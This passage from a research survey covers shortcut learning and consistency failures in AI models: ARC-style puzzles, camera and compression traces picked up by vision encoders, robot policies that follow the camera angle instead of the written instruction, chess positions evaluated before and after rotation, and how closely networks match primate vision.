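In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for the colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits every example but gives the wrong answer on the test grid, and the numbers it uses to break ties are arbitrary. In a preliminary check with a later model, GPT-5.2, replacing the numbers with symbols such as "!" and "?" substantially reduced accuracy on the first two versions of ARC-AGI.

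The opposite error occurs when the models are given the puzzles as images. In that format, o3 solved only 29% of them, but 40% of its rules described the intended concept. Its score understates how often it identified the concept, because it often failed to apply a correct rule.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues tested consistency instead in *ConceptARC at Scale* (November 2026). They made 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids but got all ten right in only 23% of the puzzles. If its successes had been spread at random, it would have got all ten right in about 1% (0.63 to the tenth power). So it evidently found the whole rule for some puzzles, and for many others a rule that worked on only some of the grids. It did best on finding the centre (83%) and much worse on "same or different" (36%)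 and counting (33%). The study left out the strongest commercial models.

A small network trained only on these puzzles did much better with more examples. It solved 18% of the test grids with three examples of each rule and 77% with 24. None of the large models reached 77%, but they were given only three examples of each rule.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B. In 73% of comparisons, two puzzles that called for the same action, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced more similar activity in a middle layer than two that called for different actions. The figure was 65% for puzzles that shared a concept, such as "inside and outside". Chance is 50%. The model seems to organise the puzzles more by the action they call for than by the concept that determines where to apply it. The researchers didn't alter this activity, so they can't say whether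 the model's answers depend on it.

### Traces of the camera

Larger image collections can introduce surface cues that nobody can see. Every digital photograph carries slight traces of the camera and of later processing, such as how strongly the file was compressed as a JPEG. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) show that general vision encoders pick up these traces. A simple probe on an encoder's output can predict the compression setting or the make of the camera much better than chance.

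To test whether the traces interfere with recognition, the researchers gave each test picture the label of the most similar pictures in a stored collection. In one condition, the stored pictures of the right category had the same processing as the test picture and all the others had different processing. In the other, they reversed this. An encoder that ignored processing would do equally well in both, but accuracy differed, so the encoders were partly matching pictures by their processing instead of their contents.

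The cause appears to be a link in the training data between what a picture shows and how it was taken. Photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differ in exposure time. To test this, Stojnić and colleagues assigned each ImageNet category one of 22 compression settings and varied how often its pictures used that setting. The stronger the link, the better the trained network's activity predicted the compression. It also better predicted properties the researchers had not linked to the categories, such as the camera make. When the link was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test pictures but rose on test pictures with the same artificial link.

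Training on more data doesn't necessarily make networks less sensitive to such a cue. Compression is naturally more strongly linked to category in the larger version of ImageNet than in the standard one, and networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression. Blurring the training pictures, distorting their colours and turning some of them grey made networks much less sensitive to both camera and processing. This sensitivity can be useful, because the traces left by cameras and processing help to distinguish real photographs from generated ones.

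### Robots that follow the viewpoint

Language should help a robot ignore the scenery, because the instruction states what to do. In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (October 2026), Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues tested models that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They trained each model on two tasks in a simulated kitchen-like setting with bowls, always filming each task from its own angle. Then they gave the model the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other.

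In training, the instruction and the angle predicted the correct bowl equally well, and several models followed the angle and reached for the wrong bowl. SmolVLA, one of the smaller models, never did. When the researchers replaced its vision-language component with others, most of the new versions did worse. One of these components, Qwen2.5-VL, had the best average score on general benchmarks, yet the robot model built on it often followed the angle instead of the instruction. A larger or generally better model can therefore still take this shortcut. Even a robot that avoids it and reaches for the right bowl can fail to complete the task.

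The researchers then blocked the flow of information from the image or the instruction, one layer at a time. In the early layers, the image pushed the planned movement towards the task that went with the camera angle. In SmolVLA, the instruction corrected this in later layers, but in the models that took the shortcut, the correction was weak or absent. The chess network also changed its choice partway through, but it found the right move first and then played another.

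Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that predicts the task from the image alone. Training adjusts the visual part of the model to make that classifier fail, so the image becomes less predictive of the task and the model relies more on the instruction. In simulation and on real robots, this reduced the shortcut and often eliminated it. The method needs task labels, but nobody has to identify the visual cue behind the shortcut.

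### A chess position turned around

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to evaluate chess positions without pawns, and then the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. Pawns move in only one direction, so without them or castling, the rotation doesn't affect the correct evaluation. The researchers counted a pair as consistent if the two evaluations differed by no more than 300 centipawns, a generous limit equal to three pawns. Grok 4.1 Fast did best, with 10.6% of 500 pairs consistent.

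The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.1 gave ordinary scores to both positions in 366 pairs, and in 352 of those the scores were too far apart. Other models often refused to evaluate a rotated position because they judged it illegal. In 818 answers, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although every position had one king of each colour.

The models received the positions as lines of letters and digits, not as pictures, and those phantom kings suggest that many errors came from misreading the notation. The models did much better when the researchers flipped the board left to right, and the best model got 76% of those pairs right. So the experiment shows that the models' evaluations depend on familiar ways of writing a position, but it gives little evidence of whether they understand what makes a position good once they have read it correctly. Five of the six models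 also answered without written reasoning, and all six are now a year old. Earlier work found that even dedicated chess engines sometimes change their evaluation when the board is rotated, though a deeper search made one of them, Stockfish, much more consistent.

### Accuracy and likeness to primate vision

Neuroscientists once had good reason to expect that more accurate networks would also process images more as people do. About a year after AlexNet appeared in 2012, Yamins and colleagues found that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures much like neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the primate brain involved in recognising objects. To measure this similarity, researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and a network, fit a weighted sum of the network's units to each neuron's activity, and check how well that sum predicts the neuron's response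 to other pictures.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that the trend has reversed. The best predictions improved as ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and got worse beyond that. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better than human accuracy on ImageNet, predicted the neurons' responses no better than a small network from 2019. The researchers found the same reversal when they compared the parts of a picture that networks relied on with the parts that people had marked as important.

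A network can become more accurate without relying on the same features as people, because any feature that predicts the label can lower the loss. Suppose an animal's visible form is enough for people to label 90 of 100 pictures, and the background reveals the label in six of the other ten. A network that gets 90 right may be using the same features as a person. To reach 96, it must either use the background or read the form better than people can. Linsley and colleagues think the most accurate networks depend on features that people don't use, such as background textures and statistics of the whole picture. The network whose important image regions best matched people's was a ResNet-50 trained adversarially, which discourages the use of patterns that people can't see.

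The reversal isn't inevitable, since networks predicted the monkeys' neurons better when the researchers trained them to rely on the parts that people had marked. VGGT's agreement with people about which shapes are hard to tell apart also suggests that a different training task can produce more human-like behaviour without copying people. Linsley and colleagues' comparison mostly covers networks that label photographs, so it doesn't show how the newest vision-language models compare.

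### Which of the old failures remain?

Some failures have largely disappeared, though not all in the same system. The strongest vision-language models can tell left from right in a clear photograph. VGGT matches human performance on three-dimensional shape but can't name objects. Large transformers trained with captions can use the arrangement of an animal's parts, and GPT-4o comes close to human performance on broken outlines.

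Models still rely on surface cues, but the cue may now be a compression setting or a camera angle instead of grass. Open models also still have difficulty with sameness. The best score on the new "same or different" puzzles was 44%, although these puzzles require an exact grid as the answer and are much harder than the old yes-or-no question.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the strongest models of late 2026 on the leopard-print sofa, the elephant in the living room or the single planted pixel. Such a test would need new pictures. Khurshudov's sofa has been on the web since 2015, along with discussions of why it fooled a network, so a model that labels it correctly today may have been trained on that picture. Likewise, a fair test of KataGo's new transformers on rings would need an adversary trained against them.
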